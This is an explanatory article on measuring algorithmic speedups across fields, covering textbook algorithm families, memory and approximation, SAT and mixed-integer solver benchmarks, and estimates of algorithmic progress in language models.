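# How fast algorithms improve in different fields, and whether machine learning is unusual

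## What an algorithmic speedup is and how it is measured

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an answer. For example, an algorithm might sort a list of numbers or find the shortest route between two towns on a road map. Most problems can be solved by more than one algorithm, and some algorithms need far more operations than others to reach the same answer. Computing has become faster both because engineers have built machines that carry out more operations per second and because mathematicians and programmers have found algorithms that need fewer operations.

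People have long asked how much better algorithms have contributed to computing speed, but the evidence is thin. In 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a body of senior scientists who advise the US president, wrote that in many areas algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, objected that the council had based this claim on one example, linear solvers. Researchers have also studied the question to understand progress in artificial intelligence. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected histories of algorithms to help judge how fast a future machine intelligence might improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, placed language modelling among the fastest-improving fields on record. Whether such comparisons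 hold depends a good deal on how each field's rate of improvement was measured.

Suppose someone is looking for one name in an alphabetical list of a million. Reading from the top takes up to a million comparisons. The alternative is to look at the middle name, discard the half of the list that cannot contain the target, and do the same again with what remains. Twenty halvings exhaust the list, because 2 multiplied by itself twenty times is slightly more than a million. (This works only because the list is already in order. Sorting it first would cost more than a single scan.) The algorithmic speedup is the ratio of the two counts:

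speedup = operations of the old method ÷ operations of the new method

Both counts must refer to the same problem and the same standard of answer. Here the speedup is 1,000,000 ÷ 20, or 50,000.

A measured speedup depends as much on how good the answer must be as on the problem being solved. Henning (2021), in *How Many VAXes Fit in the Palms of Your Hands?*, repeats an engineer's joke from 1982 that he could make a program run as fast as anyone liked if the answers didn't have to be correct. For finding a shortest route, the standard is clear, because a route either is the shortest or is not. Image recognition has no such natural standard, so researchers choose a score on some test and measure how much computation each method needs to reach it. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points to image recognition results in which the estimated rate of improvement changes by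 a factor of ten depending on the score chosen.

Gains from hardware and gains from algorithms multiply. Running time equals the number of operations divided by the operations a machine performs per second, so a method that needs a tenth of the operations, on a machine a thousand times as fast, finishes in a ten-thousandth of the time. The credit can be divided by counting factors of ten, which means taking logarithms. In this example, the algorithm supplied one of the four factors and the hardware three. This arithmetic assumes that a machine performs both methods' operations at the same speed, which is only roughly true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, concede that nobody can separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains entirely, since programmers write for the features of new chips and the demands of new algorithms can guide chip design.

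### Problem size and constant factors

The speedup of 50,000 applies only to a list of a million names. Computer scientists write n for the problem size, the amount of input an algorithm must process. Scanning takes about n steps, and halving takes about log₂ n, the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. Sherry and Thompson use the same two growth rates to show how the speedup grows with problem size, from 2 at n = 4 to 4 at n = 16. At n = 1,000 it is about 100.

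Asymptotic complexity describes only how the number of operations grows with the input size, n. An algorithm has complexity O(n²) if, for large inputs, it takes at most some fixed multiple of n² operations. For example, one way of sorting n file names might take 0.5(n² + n) operations, which is 500,500 for a thousand names. Its complexity is written as O(n²), without the smaller term or the factor of 0.5.

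For one algorithm, that doubles the estimate. In a ratio of two algorithms, the error cancels if their constants are similar, but not if the newer one grows more slowly and has a much larger constant. A method that takes 1,000n operations is slower than one that takes n² until the input passes a thousand items. The best-known example of large constants is the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Its constants are so large that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented it or its successors. To check how common this problem is, they reconstructed step counts, including constants, for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families they studied. The improvements were nearly the same as without constants. They acknowledge that the effect could be larger in the remaining 35%, because complicated algorithms are more likely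 to have large constants and their steps are harder to count.

The measured speedup also depends on which problem size is used for the comparison. One can compare the two methods on the size of problem people usually solved with the old method, or on the size they solve with the new one. If people used to search lists of a thousand names and now search lists of a million, the speedup is 100 by the first measure and 50,000 by the second. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* raises the same issue for neural networks and notes that there is little reliable experimental evidence on how much the two figures differ.

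### From a total factor to a doubling time

Studies report their findings as total factors, yearly rates or doubling times, and the three are interchangeable. If a speedup of S accumulated over t years, the average yearly gain is

g = S^(1/t) − 1

and the doubling time, in years, is

T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rates of 6%, 15% and 28% in the table are the medians that Sherry and Thompson found for textbook algorithms on problems of a thousand, a million and a billion items.

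| Yearly gain | Doubling time | Total factor after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 12 years | 1.8 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 |
| 28% | 2.8 years | 12 |
| 41% | 2 years | 32 |
| 200% (threefold a year) | 7.6 months | 59,000 |

A threefold improvement a year is close to the pace Ho and colleagues estimate for language models. Their central estimate is a doubling every 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year.

These conversions are easy to get wrong. "Threefold a year" means g = 2, not 3. A program whose running time falls by 50% has become 100% faster. Doubling times are combined by adding their reciprocals, not the times themselves, so if hardware speed and algorithmic efficiency each double every two years, the work done doubles every year.

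A yearly rate can also make progress look steadier than it was. Sherry and Thompson found that textbook algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps. If a problem's only improvement in fifty years were the jump from scanning to halving, a factor of 50,000, the formula would give 24% a year, even though there was no improvement in 49 of those years.

### Hardware yardsticks

A rate of 15% a year is usually judged against improvements in hardware. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, put the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. A chip with twice as many transistors does not necessarily run a given program twice as fast.

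The standard measure of computer speed is SPECInt, a set of test programs from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit group of hardware and software vendors, universities and researchers. The programs do mostly whole-number and logical work, such as compiling code, compressing data and searching chess positions. According to SPEC's guide to the 2017 version, testers score each program by dividing its time on a fixed reference machine by its time on the machine under test. One program took 1,775 seconds on the reference machine and about 354 on another, which gives a score of 5. The overall result is the geometric mean of these scores, an average suited to ratios.

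SPEC's first reference machine was the VAX 11/780, a 1978 computer whose score was defined as 1. Henning ran the original test on one core of a 2021 Intel chip and got 17,826, which he labels an estimate because he had to alter the old code to make it run. The score therefore grew by about 26% a year over 43 years, doubling about every three years.

Hardware growth slowed over the period that average covers. SPEC replaces its test programs every few years, most recently in May 2026, when it went from 43 programs to 52 (SPEC, 2026), and it warns that scores from different versions are not convertible in general. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) links the versions anyway, using a statistical model fitted to machines that have results on both sides of a change. It estimates yearly growth of 26.2% for the 1992 version, 14.2% for the 2000 version and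 10.5% for the 2017 version, so the doubling time rose from three years to nearly seven. An algorithm family improving by a steady 15% a year would have lagged well behind hardware in the 1990s but outpaced it recently, so a claim that algorithms improve faster than hardware needs to specify the period.

SPECInt scores depend on both software and hardware. SPEC says the tests stress the memory and the compiler as well as the processor, and a compiler is software that translates source code into machine instructions. Some software progress therefore counts as hardware progress when SPECInt is used to measure hardware.

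### Four ways of measuring

The easiest way to measure a speedup is to count operations on paper. This requires an exactly stated problem and published results on how each algorithm's operation count grows with the input size n. Because nothing has to be run, the method also covers algorithms older than any surviving computer. Sherry and Thompson applied it to 113 families of textbook algorithms. The published counts normally describe the worst case, meaning the input of a given size that takes the most operations, so an algorithm that is much faster on everyday inputs but no faster on the worst one counts as no progress. The method can also overstate progress, since going from 2²ⁿ operations to 2ⁿ is a huge gain by the formula, but with a billion items both counts are beyond any computer. Sherry and Thompson score such cases as zero.

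Running old and new software on the same machine measures the speedup on problems that people want solved, rather than in the worst case. A time-leap experiment runs both on an old machine as well as a new one, so that new programs on old hardware can be compared directly with old programs on new hardware. Fichte and colleagues did this for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true.

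Such an experiment needs old computers and programs that still work. The researchers compare the search for twenty-year-old code to "digging through a burnt library". The source code of one solver from 2003 seems lost, and another old program would not run on any recent version of Linux. The researchers had to install a current operating system on the 1999 computer, and they rebuilt old solvers with a current compiler, so the old software was partly modern.

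The choice of test problems causes more trouble. New programs finish problems that are too easy almost at once, and old programs never finish ones that are too hard, so there is no ratio to calculate for those. Fichte and colleagues gave each solver 200 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and counted how many it finished. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't produce a speedup factor. A program can also be badly matched to a machine. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 solver competition, solved 195 problems on the 2019 computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the 1999 computer, where a solver from 2016 solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect this is partly because of tuning for modern hardware. Grace warns that problem sets assembled afterwards to illustrate progress tend to overstate it, so she puts more trust in competitions and in problems singled out early.

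Sometimes the only record is of total progress, as newer programs ran on newer machines. In such cases, Grace subtracts hardware's approximate share and credits the rest to software. This requires an estimate of how much faster hardware improves the recorded measure, and the result can depend heavily on that estimate. Chess programs, by her account, gained about 50 points a year over four decades on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score. Suppose processor speed doubled every two years. If a doubling adds 60 points, a figure from chess forums that Grace reports, hardware supplied 30 of the yearly 50. She also analyzes a hardware change at one Swedish rating list, which suggests that a doubling adds between 0 and 30 points. At 10 points, hardware supplied only 5 of the yearly 50. Software's share is therefore 40% if a doubling adds 60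 points and 90% if it adds 10. Any gain the hardware estimate misses, such as one from a switch to more processors, is counted as algorithmic progress.

Neural networks are too complicated for researchers to count their steps on paper, and re-running many generations of them is expensive. Ho and colleagues instead fitted an equation to published results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation estimates a model's error in predicting text from its size, the amount of training text and its publication date. After accounting for size and data, they attribute the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. They express this improvement as growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

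The method needs a lot of data, and the data are noisy. The 95% confidence interval around 8.4 months runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from more than sixfold a year down to 1.8-fold. Larger models and better methods also arrived in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. And the equation assumes one steady rate of improvement for models of every size. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues say they observe no gain of that size in their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments with small models in which all the innovations tested gave a combined gain of about eightfold. Both figures could be right if the speedup grows with the compute used, much as it grows with n in the search for a name.

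## Textbook algorithms: how often the worst case gets faster

The history of one problem, such as the linear solvers that the president's advisers relied on, cannot show how fast a typical algorithm improves. Sherry and Thompson therefore used problems that textbook authors had chosen. They picked eleven fields that the syllabuses of twenty leading computer science departments had in common, including cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics. In each field they took one textbook for every decade since the 1960s, for a total of 57 books, because some fields had no textbooks in the early decades.

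Sherry and Thompson grouped algorithms into families, one for each problem that a textbook treated as important. They required at least one research paper on the problem, which excluded teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi. They traced the problems through more than 1,137 research papers and ended with 113 families of about eight algorithms each. An algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the growth rate of the worst-case running time, for example from O(n²) to O(n log n). Most algorithms do not, and the average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm.

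The survey covers exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer to a precisely stated problem. It excludes methods that give only approximate answers, and tasks such as finding the edges in a photograph, where nobody can prove that an answer is right. It also excludes quantum algorithms and improvements that only save memory or divide the same work among several processors. A program can therefore become much faster in practice without changing the survey's numbers.

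Each family's score is its yearly gain, S^(1/t) − 1, where S is the speedup from the family's first algorithm to its best at a chosen problem size n, and t is a number of years.

Some problems have no obvious n. For a matrix, Sherry and Thompson let n be the number of entries, so the schoolbook way of multiplying two square matrices takes n^1.5 steps. Textbooks usually call this method cubic because they let n be the length of a side. A road map has both junctions and roads, and the number of steps an algorithm takes can depend on each differently. For such problems, Sherry and Thompson looked up the ratio that researchers in the field typically work with, such as five roads to a junction, and kept it fixed as n grew.

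### The maximum-subarray problem and the choice of years

The maximum-subarray problem, which comes up in genetics, is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of numbers, some of them negative. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −2, that stretch is 4, −1, 6, which adds up to 9.

Ulf Grenander posed the problem in 1977 with a brute-force solution that tries every starting point with every end point and adds up each stretch from scratch. This takes on the order of n³ steps. He then cut the count to n² by keeping a running total, so that lengthening a stretch by one number takes one addition. Within two years of the original solution, Shamos had found a method that takes on the order of n log n steps. It splits the list in half, solves each half the same way, and then checks the stretches that cross the middle.

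Kadane's 1982 method takes only n steps. It reads the list once and, at each number, computes the largest sum of any stretch ending there. This is either the number alone or the number plus the previous sum, whichever is larger. For the list above, the sums are 3, −2, 4, 3, 9 and 7, and the answer is the largest of them, 9.

| Algorithm | Growth | Steps for a million numbers | Gain over the previous one |
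|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force (1977) | n³ | 10¹⁸ | |
| Grenander's running total | n² | 10¹² | 1,000,000 |
| Shamos's halving | n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000 |
| Kadane's single pass (1982) | n | 10⁶ | 20 |

The total gain is a factor of 10¹², all of it made within five years. With t = 5, the formula gives about 250-fold a year (25,000%), or a doubling every six or seven weeks. Nobody has lowered the growth rate since. If the window runs from 1977 to 2019 instead, t is 42 and the average improvement falls to about 1.9-fold a year (93%). Extending the window to 2026 lowers it to 76%, although the algorithms are the same as they were in 1982.

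The short window runs from the first breakthrough to the last, so it measures how fast people improved the algorithm while they were still improving it. That always overstates the long-run rate. The long window also counts the years without improvement, which makes it fairer for comparisons with hardware, which improved in nearly every year. It is also a safer guide to how much the algorithm for a randomly chosen problem will improve over the next decade.

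Sherry and Thompson start measuring no earlier than 1940, so that methods dating back to the ancient Greeks do not get an average near zero merely because they are old. They do not state the end year, an omission that matters a great deal for some families and hardly at all for others.

### Two extremes and a thin middle

The 110 families with comparable growth rates cluster at two extremes. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% gained more than 1,000% a year because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. A polynomial algorithm's running time grows as a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, while an exponential algorithm's running time multiplies with every item added. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares exponential growth to guessing the combination of a lock, where each extra dial means ten times as many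 combinations, so a thief might manage four dials but could never manage fifty.

Matrix chain multiplication is one of the families that made this jump. The problem is to find the order of multiplying a row of matrices that takes the fewest multiplications of individual numbers. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives the example of three matrices, 6 by 5, 5 by 8 and 8 by 4. Starting with the first pair takes 432 multiplications, and the only other order, starting with the second pair, takes 280. With 101 matrices there are about 9 × 10⁵⁶ possible orders, too many for any computer to try one by one. In 1973 Godbole showed how to find the best order for n matrices in about n³ steps, or roughly a million for this longer chain, by solving every short stretch first and reusing those answers for longer ones. Hu and Shing reduced the number of steps to n log n in 1981.

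The choice of window makes little difference for a family like this. Going from 2ⁿ steps to n³ at n = 1,000 is a gain of about 10²⁹², which averages about 5,000-fold a year even over 79 years. The window also doesn't affect families that never improved. It does affect the rest, which make up a little under 40% of the total and include the median family.

The table sets the medians beside an invented family whose only improvement in 75 years was one step from n² to n log n.

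| Problem size | Median yearly gain | Families that beat hardware | One step from n² to n log n in 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 6% | 18% | 6% |
| A million | 15% | 30% | 16% |
| A billion | 28% | 43% | 26% |

The invented family closely matches the medians. A median of 15% a year is therefore about what a single good idea yields when its gain is spread over slightly more than a working lifetime. The rate rises with problem size, as it did for searching a list of names. For nearest-neighbour search in the survey, the gain grows from 15-fold at a hundred items to about four million-fold at a hundred million.

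The three medians were the same in an early draft by Sherry and Thompson, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, which sorted much the same material into 128 families. They might have moved with the boundaries between families, because nearly half the families are at or near zero and the median lies close to the edge of that group. In the draft, the shares of families that beat hardware were 17%, 30% and 45%.

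The measure of hardware progress is the growth of SPECInt scores from 1978 to 2017. The draft puts the total gain at 50,000-fold, or about 32% a year. The median algorithm family improved faster than that only when problems reach about a trillion items. The common claim that algorithms have improved faster than hardware is therefore false for most textbook problems at any size the survey tabulates, though one family in seven did improve far faster.

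The two rates also cover different periods. The hardware average starts in 1978, while an algorithm's average can start as early as 1940. Hardware growth has slowed in recent years, but so has progress on textbook algorithms.

### Why progress slowed after the 1970s

In the 1970s, researchers produced the first algorithms for 23 new families and improved 34% of existing families. The share that improved fell in later decades, and Liu puts it at 7% for the 2010s. Between 1940 and 2019, a cubic algorithm had on average a 1.55% chance per year of becoming quadratic, which means even odds after about 44 years. The yearly chance was higher than this average early on and has been lower since.

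Sherry and Thompson offer several possible reasons. Some algorithms may have reached their theoretical limit. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first, leaving ones that are smaller or harder to find. Or they may have moved on to approximate methods, although slow progress on exact algorithms could also have caused that move.

Liu tested the idea of a theoretical limit by collecting lower bounds for the same 113 families. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. For example, a list of three names can be in six different orders. Comparing two names has two possible outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and any method that sorts by comparison will sometimes need a third. By the same reasoning, sorting a million names will sometimes take about 18.5 million comparisons. Mergesort, an old method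 that sorts small parts of a list and merges them, never needs more than about 19 million, so no comparison method can do much better in the worst case.

For each family, Liu started with the papers that presented the best algorithms and followed citations to the strongest known lower bound. In 64% of the families, the bound matches the best algorithm up to constant factors. In another 15%, the gap is smaller than a factor of n. Only four families still have room for an exponential improvement.

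Many of these proofs are trivial. Thirty-two families have linear-time algorithms, and no algorithm can improve on linear time for them, usually because it must at least read its input. For example, the linear running time reached for the maximum-subarray problem in 1982 can't be improved. Kadane's method looks at each number once, and a method that skipped a number could miss the answer.

Other proofs took decades. The edit distance between two strings of letters is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one into the other, and biologists use it to compare DNA. In 1968, Vintsyuk published an algorithm that takes n² steps for strings of n letters. In 2015, two teams proved that no algorithm can be substantially faster if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are, is true. About 15% of the lower bounds in the collection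 depend on a conjecture of this kind or on P ≠ NP, the belief that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no polynomial algorithm.

The count of optimal families also includes the NP-hard problems. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these would disprove P ≠ NP, and their best exact algorithms take exponential time. Liu treats them as settled, but an exponential algorithm can improve a good deal while remaining exponential, because a proof that the growth must be exponential does not establish how steep it must be.

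Many families already have an optimal algorithm, which explains much of the slowdown but probably not all of it. About eight of the 113 families (7%) improved during the 2010s. If 41 families (36%) were still short of their bound in 2021, then at most a fifth of those with room to improve did so that decade. In the 1970s a third of all families improved, even counting any that had no room to improve. Progress therefore slowed even on the open problems, as one would expect if the easier improvements came first. The sample may also exaggerate how finished the field is because, as Liu points out, problems that make it into textbooks have usually had a lot of attention.

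### Memory

Algorithms can also improve by needing less memory. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 800 algorithms from the same collection, now sorted into 118 families. It estimated how much working memory each algorithm needs beyond its input and output. Most of these figures had to be derived for the study, because only 14% of the original papers gave one. In nearly 80% of the families, no later algorithm has improved on the first one's memory use.

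Often there was little memory to save. Brute force for the maximum-subarray problem is very slow, but it needs only a few memory cells however long the list is. In the collection, 84% of families have an algorithm whose working memory grows no faster than the input. That is hard to improve on, so the 80% partly reflects how little memory the first algorithms used. Rome and colleagues add that researchers may have cared less about memory than about speed.

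Where memory use did improve, it improved faster than the access speed of DRAM, the chips used as a computer's main memory. Rome and colleagues estimate that access speed has risen by only 3% a year since 2000. Most of the improving families also improved faster than DRAM capacity, which grew by 24% a year. Rome and colleagues measure each family from its first algorithm to its current best, which favours the algorithms because it leaves out the years since the last improvement. Using less memory also does not always mean fewer accesses, since a program can read the same cell many times.

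The fastest algorithm for a problem sometimes needs more memory than a slower one. Shamos's n log n method for the maximum subarray, published in 1978, was faster than Grenander's but needed slightly more working memory, so the better choice depended on which resource was scarcer. Kadane's method, from 1982, was best in both speed and memory. Today 17% of families have no algorithm that is best in both, and that share has grown by nearly two percentage points per decade. In those families, measuring only speed leaves out the extra memory that the fastest algorithms need.

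### Parallel algorithms

Adding a million numbers takes about a million additions in any order. But with enough processors, one can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 20 rounds. Computer scientists call the total number of operations the work, and the time needed with enough processors the span. Work divided by span is an algorithm's parallelism, which indicates how many processors it can use (*Nearly Work-Efficient Parallel Algorithm for Digraph Reachability*, 2017). For this sum, the parallelism is about 50,000.

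Other problems are much harder to divide. The standard way to find every place reachable from a starting point in a network is to move outward one link at a time. If the network is a single chain of n places, this can take about n steps, one after another, and extra processors don't make it faster.

Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, collected parallel algorithms and compared their history with that of sequential algorithms, which carry out one step at a time. Since the 1980s, more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), summarizing this work in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, report that over half of the problems have at least one parallel algorithm. The speedup depends on the number of processors, and is typically 10 to 100 times on a personal computer and around a million times on a supercomputer.

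Tontici found that most of these algorithms do not reduce the number of operations, so they are not algorithmic speedups in the sense of needing less computation. They are useful because they let a program benefit from hardware that has gained processors while each single processor has improved more slowly. A study that compares running times on an old and a new machine could easily credit such a gain to either the algorithm or the hardware.

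### Approximation

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known exact algorithm takes exponential time. A much faster approximate algorithm takes about n³ steps for n stops and guarantees a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Li and colleagues say it can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Whether a trip that could be 50% longer than the shortest is acceptable depends on the use.

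Li and colleagues asked how often such a bargain exists. Of the 118 problems in the collection, 60 have no approximation algorithm at all. Some of these are yes-or-no questions, where "nearly right" has no clear meaning, and others have attracted too little interest. For 30 more, the known algorithms solve a different version of the problem or nobody has analysed their speed or their error. That leaves 28 problems, with 332 algorithms between them. (Elsewhere the paper says that 40% of the problems have approximation algorithms, which does not match these counts.)

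Approximation has significantly lowered the growth rate for about a fifth of the problems. Between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems now have a polynomial-time approximation algorithm, and allowing approximation raises the share of all problems that a program can solve in linear time from 35% to 43%. For three quarters of the problems that have approximation algorithms, at least one algorithm lets the user make the error as small as they like if they accept a longer running time. But about 15% of the algorithms can be off by more than 10, or by a factor of more than 10, on large problems, so their practical use is doubtful.

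Li and colleagues convert the gains into yearly rates and find no noticeable speedup for 85–90% of the problems. Several problems improve by more than 1,000% a year, and very few lie in between. The pattern is much the same for problems of a thousand, a million or a billion items and for any error tolerance of 0.1 or more. A typical small gain is in finding the distance between every pair of points in a network. Exact methods take about V³ steps for V points, while a 1999 algorithm that overestimates distances by at most 2 takes V^2.5 times the square root of log V. For a thousand points, this reduces the number of steps only about tenfold.

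These rates show how much one gains today by giving up exactness, not how fast approximation algorithms have improved. The formula divides the steps of the best exact algorithm by the steps of the best approximate one and averages the ratio over the years since the problem's first algorithm of any kind. If someone discovers a better exact algorithm, the measured contribution of approximation falls, even though the approximate algorithm is as fast as before.

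Deep learning produces approximate answers by its nature. Because so few textbook problems have approximations with guarantees, Li and colleagues expect that many functions a neural network learns will lack them too. They also doubt that machine learning will supply efficient approximations for problems in general. Their first conclusion follows if textbook problems resemble the tasks people give to neural networks. The second has weaker support, because the survey omits methods whose speed or error nobody has analysed, and a method without a proven guarantee can still do well in practice.

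### Gains on paper and gains in use

Only 11% of the papers behind the main survey give a full count of steps, including constants, so Sherry and Thompson mostly counted steps themselves from pseudocode when they checked constant factors. Counting sort, for example, has growth O(n), but its pseudocode contains four loops over the data, so they counted 4n steps. They could not plot the algorithm families that went from exponential to polynomial time in their comparison, because those gains are too large for the scale. Constants in those families fell by 28% on average, so ignoring them does not overstate the gains there either.

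Fast matrix multiplication remains the clearest exception, because the survey counts even an algorithm that nobody has implemented as an improvement. The resulting error is limited, though. For a matrix with n entries, the schoolbook method takes n^1.5 steps, and any method needs at least n because it has to read every entry. With a million entries, the largest possible gain is therefore a factor of 1,000, or about 9% a year averaged over 1940 to 2019. That is well short of hardware's rate of improvement, so unusable algorithms cannot have moved matrix multiplication into the group that beats hardware.

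They can still distort the figures for other problems. In the data of Li and colleagues, the only exact algorithm that beats cubic time for distances between all pairs of points relies on fast matrix multiplication. That algorithm may be useless in practice, so comparing approximate algorithms with it understates the benefit of approximation. For the travelling salesman problem, the comparison overstates the benefit, because when the stops are points on a map, the running time of some approximate algorithms grows only linearly but with large constants.

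Scoring a move from one exponential algorithm to another as zero understates progress. The rule is reasonable for a thousand items or more, because an algorithm that takes 1.5ⁿ steps instead of 2ⁿ would still need about 10¹⁷⁶ steps for a thousand items. At a hundred items, the same change cuts the number of steps from about 10³⁰ to 4 × 10¹⁷. A machine that performs a trillion steps a second would finish the new version in five days, compared with some 40 billion years for the old one. About a fifth of the families in Liu's collection have exponential growth in both their best algorithm and their lower bound, so the rule could miss useful progress in many of them.

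A focus on the worst case has a similar effect. By the survey's rules, there has been no progress on the travelling salesman problem, because every exact algorithm for it still takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have found the shortest trip through one set of 85,900 stops. Li and colleagues note that this took 136 years of processor time and special analysis of that one case.

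## Optimisation and logic solvers: running old and new software side by side

Companies plan production, staff rosters and delivery routes with solvers, which are general programs that take any problem of one type and search for a solution. Many of these problems are as hard in the worst case as the travelling salesman problem, yet solvers often finish them in minutes. Researchers therefore measure progress by timing old and new versions on the same collection of problems. Their estimates of the speedup range from about 5% a year to a doubling every year, and much of the difference comes from how researchers treat problems that the old software could not solve.

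### Linear and mixed-integer programming

A linear program is the problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible while keeping other sums within limits. Suppose a workshop earns 5 on each desk and 4 on each cabinet. A desk takes 6 hours of labour and 1 sheet of steel, a cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 sheets, and the workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. With x desks and y cabinets, the problem is to

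maximise 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided region, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the profit rises. Here it might start with no production, move to four desks (profit 20) and end at three desks and one and a half cabinets (profit 21). *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports that the first linear program anyone solved this way had 9 constraints and 77 variables and took 120 man-days by hand. Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the region instead. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, but these methods usually need few steps.

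Theory did not predict which methods would work best. The ellipsoid method was the first to guarantee a solution in polynomial time, but no implementation has performed satisfactorily, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). The dual simplex method, a variant that can restart from an earlier answer when someone adds a constraint, gave researchers much better results, although it has no such guarantee. On the textbook survey's scale, switching from the ellipsoid method to dual simplex would count as a step backwards.

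If the workshop cannot sell half a cabinet, its problem becomes a mixed-integer program, in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. Rounding the fractional solution is unreliable. Rounding up to three desks and two cabinets would need 26 hours of labour, more than the workshop has. Rounding down to three desks and one cabinet earns 19, less than the 20 earned by making four desks and no cabinets.

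Solvers find the best whole-number plan by branching. They split the problem into two cases, at least two cabinets or at most one, and solve each as a linear program. The first case gives two desks and two cabinets, with a profit of 18. The second gives one cabinet and 3⅓ desks, so the solver splits it again, into at most three desks (profit 19) and at least four (profit 20). This search takes five linear programs, called nodes. In larger problems, the number of nodes can double with every added variable.

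A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional plans without removing any whole-number plan. Adding an eighth of the labour limit to a quarter of the steel limit gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum cannot exceed 4. With the constraint x + y ≤ 4, the first linear program gives four desks, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

Solvers also simplify a problem before the search starts, a step called presolve. If the workshop had a rule against making more than ten desks, presolve would delete it, because there is only enough labour for four. Other routines look for good whole-number plans early, so that the solver can discard any branch that cannot beat them. By the end of the 1990s, researchers routinely solved practical problems with thousands of variables, according to *Operational Research* (2023). They also knew that branching and cutting planes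 did badly on a family of problems called market split.

### Grötschel's production-planning model

The president's science advisers took their 2010 evidence from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. He estimated that one production-planning model, a linear program, would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, making it about 43 million times faster. Grötschel attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. On those figures, the algorithms doubled in speed about once a year and the hardware about every year and a half. The total speedup was about 7.6 factors of ten, of which algorithms contributed 4.6.

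The 82 years must be an extrapolation, since the council published its report only 22 years after 1988. A larger difficulty is that speedups vary enormously from problem to problem. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) list nine mixed-integer problems that they solved with old software on an old computer and with new software on a new one. The total speedup was 33-fold for one problem and almost 44,000-fold for another, so reporting only one of the nine could give a very misleading picture of progress. Grace thinks Grötschel very likely chose his model because its speedup was large. His example is good evidence that algorithms can become tens of thousands of times faster in fifteen years, but no evidence that they usually do.

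The council also cited Grötschel's broader figure of about a 30,000-fold gain from algorithms for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2008. Robert Bixby found a similar gain when he tested successive versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver he helped create.

### Successive versions of CPLEX

Bixby started with a library of 2,791 practical problems and removed duplicates, many problems that were too easy and a few that were too hard. He used the remaining 1,852 to compare versions of CPLEX released from 1991 to 2007, apparently on a single type of machine. Grace calculates that their speed roughly doubled every year. Some versions brought more than five times as much improvement as others.

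*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) treats a longer version of this record, covering 21 years of CPLEX and its competitor Gurobi, as the fastest algorithmic progress measured in any related field over that period. It also cautions that Gurobi's chief executive, who had an incentive to show large gains, designed the benchmark and analysed the results.

Other comparisons of CPLEX versions, which Koch and colleagues summarize, give lower rates. The table adds the doubling times.

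| Problem type | Versions compared | Problems | Average speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1997 to 2001 | 677 | 2.3 | 3.3 years |
| Mixed-integer | 1991 to 2007 | 1,734 | 68 | 2.6 years |
| Mixed-integer | 1997 to 2002 | 758 | 12 | 1.4 years |
| Mixed-integer | 2002 to 2012 | 2,928 | 4.7 | 4.5 years |

The speedup of 68 is hard to reconcile with Bixby's result, because both cover the same sixteen years and apparently nearly the same problems. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 65,000.

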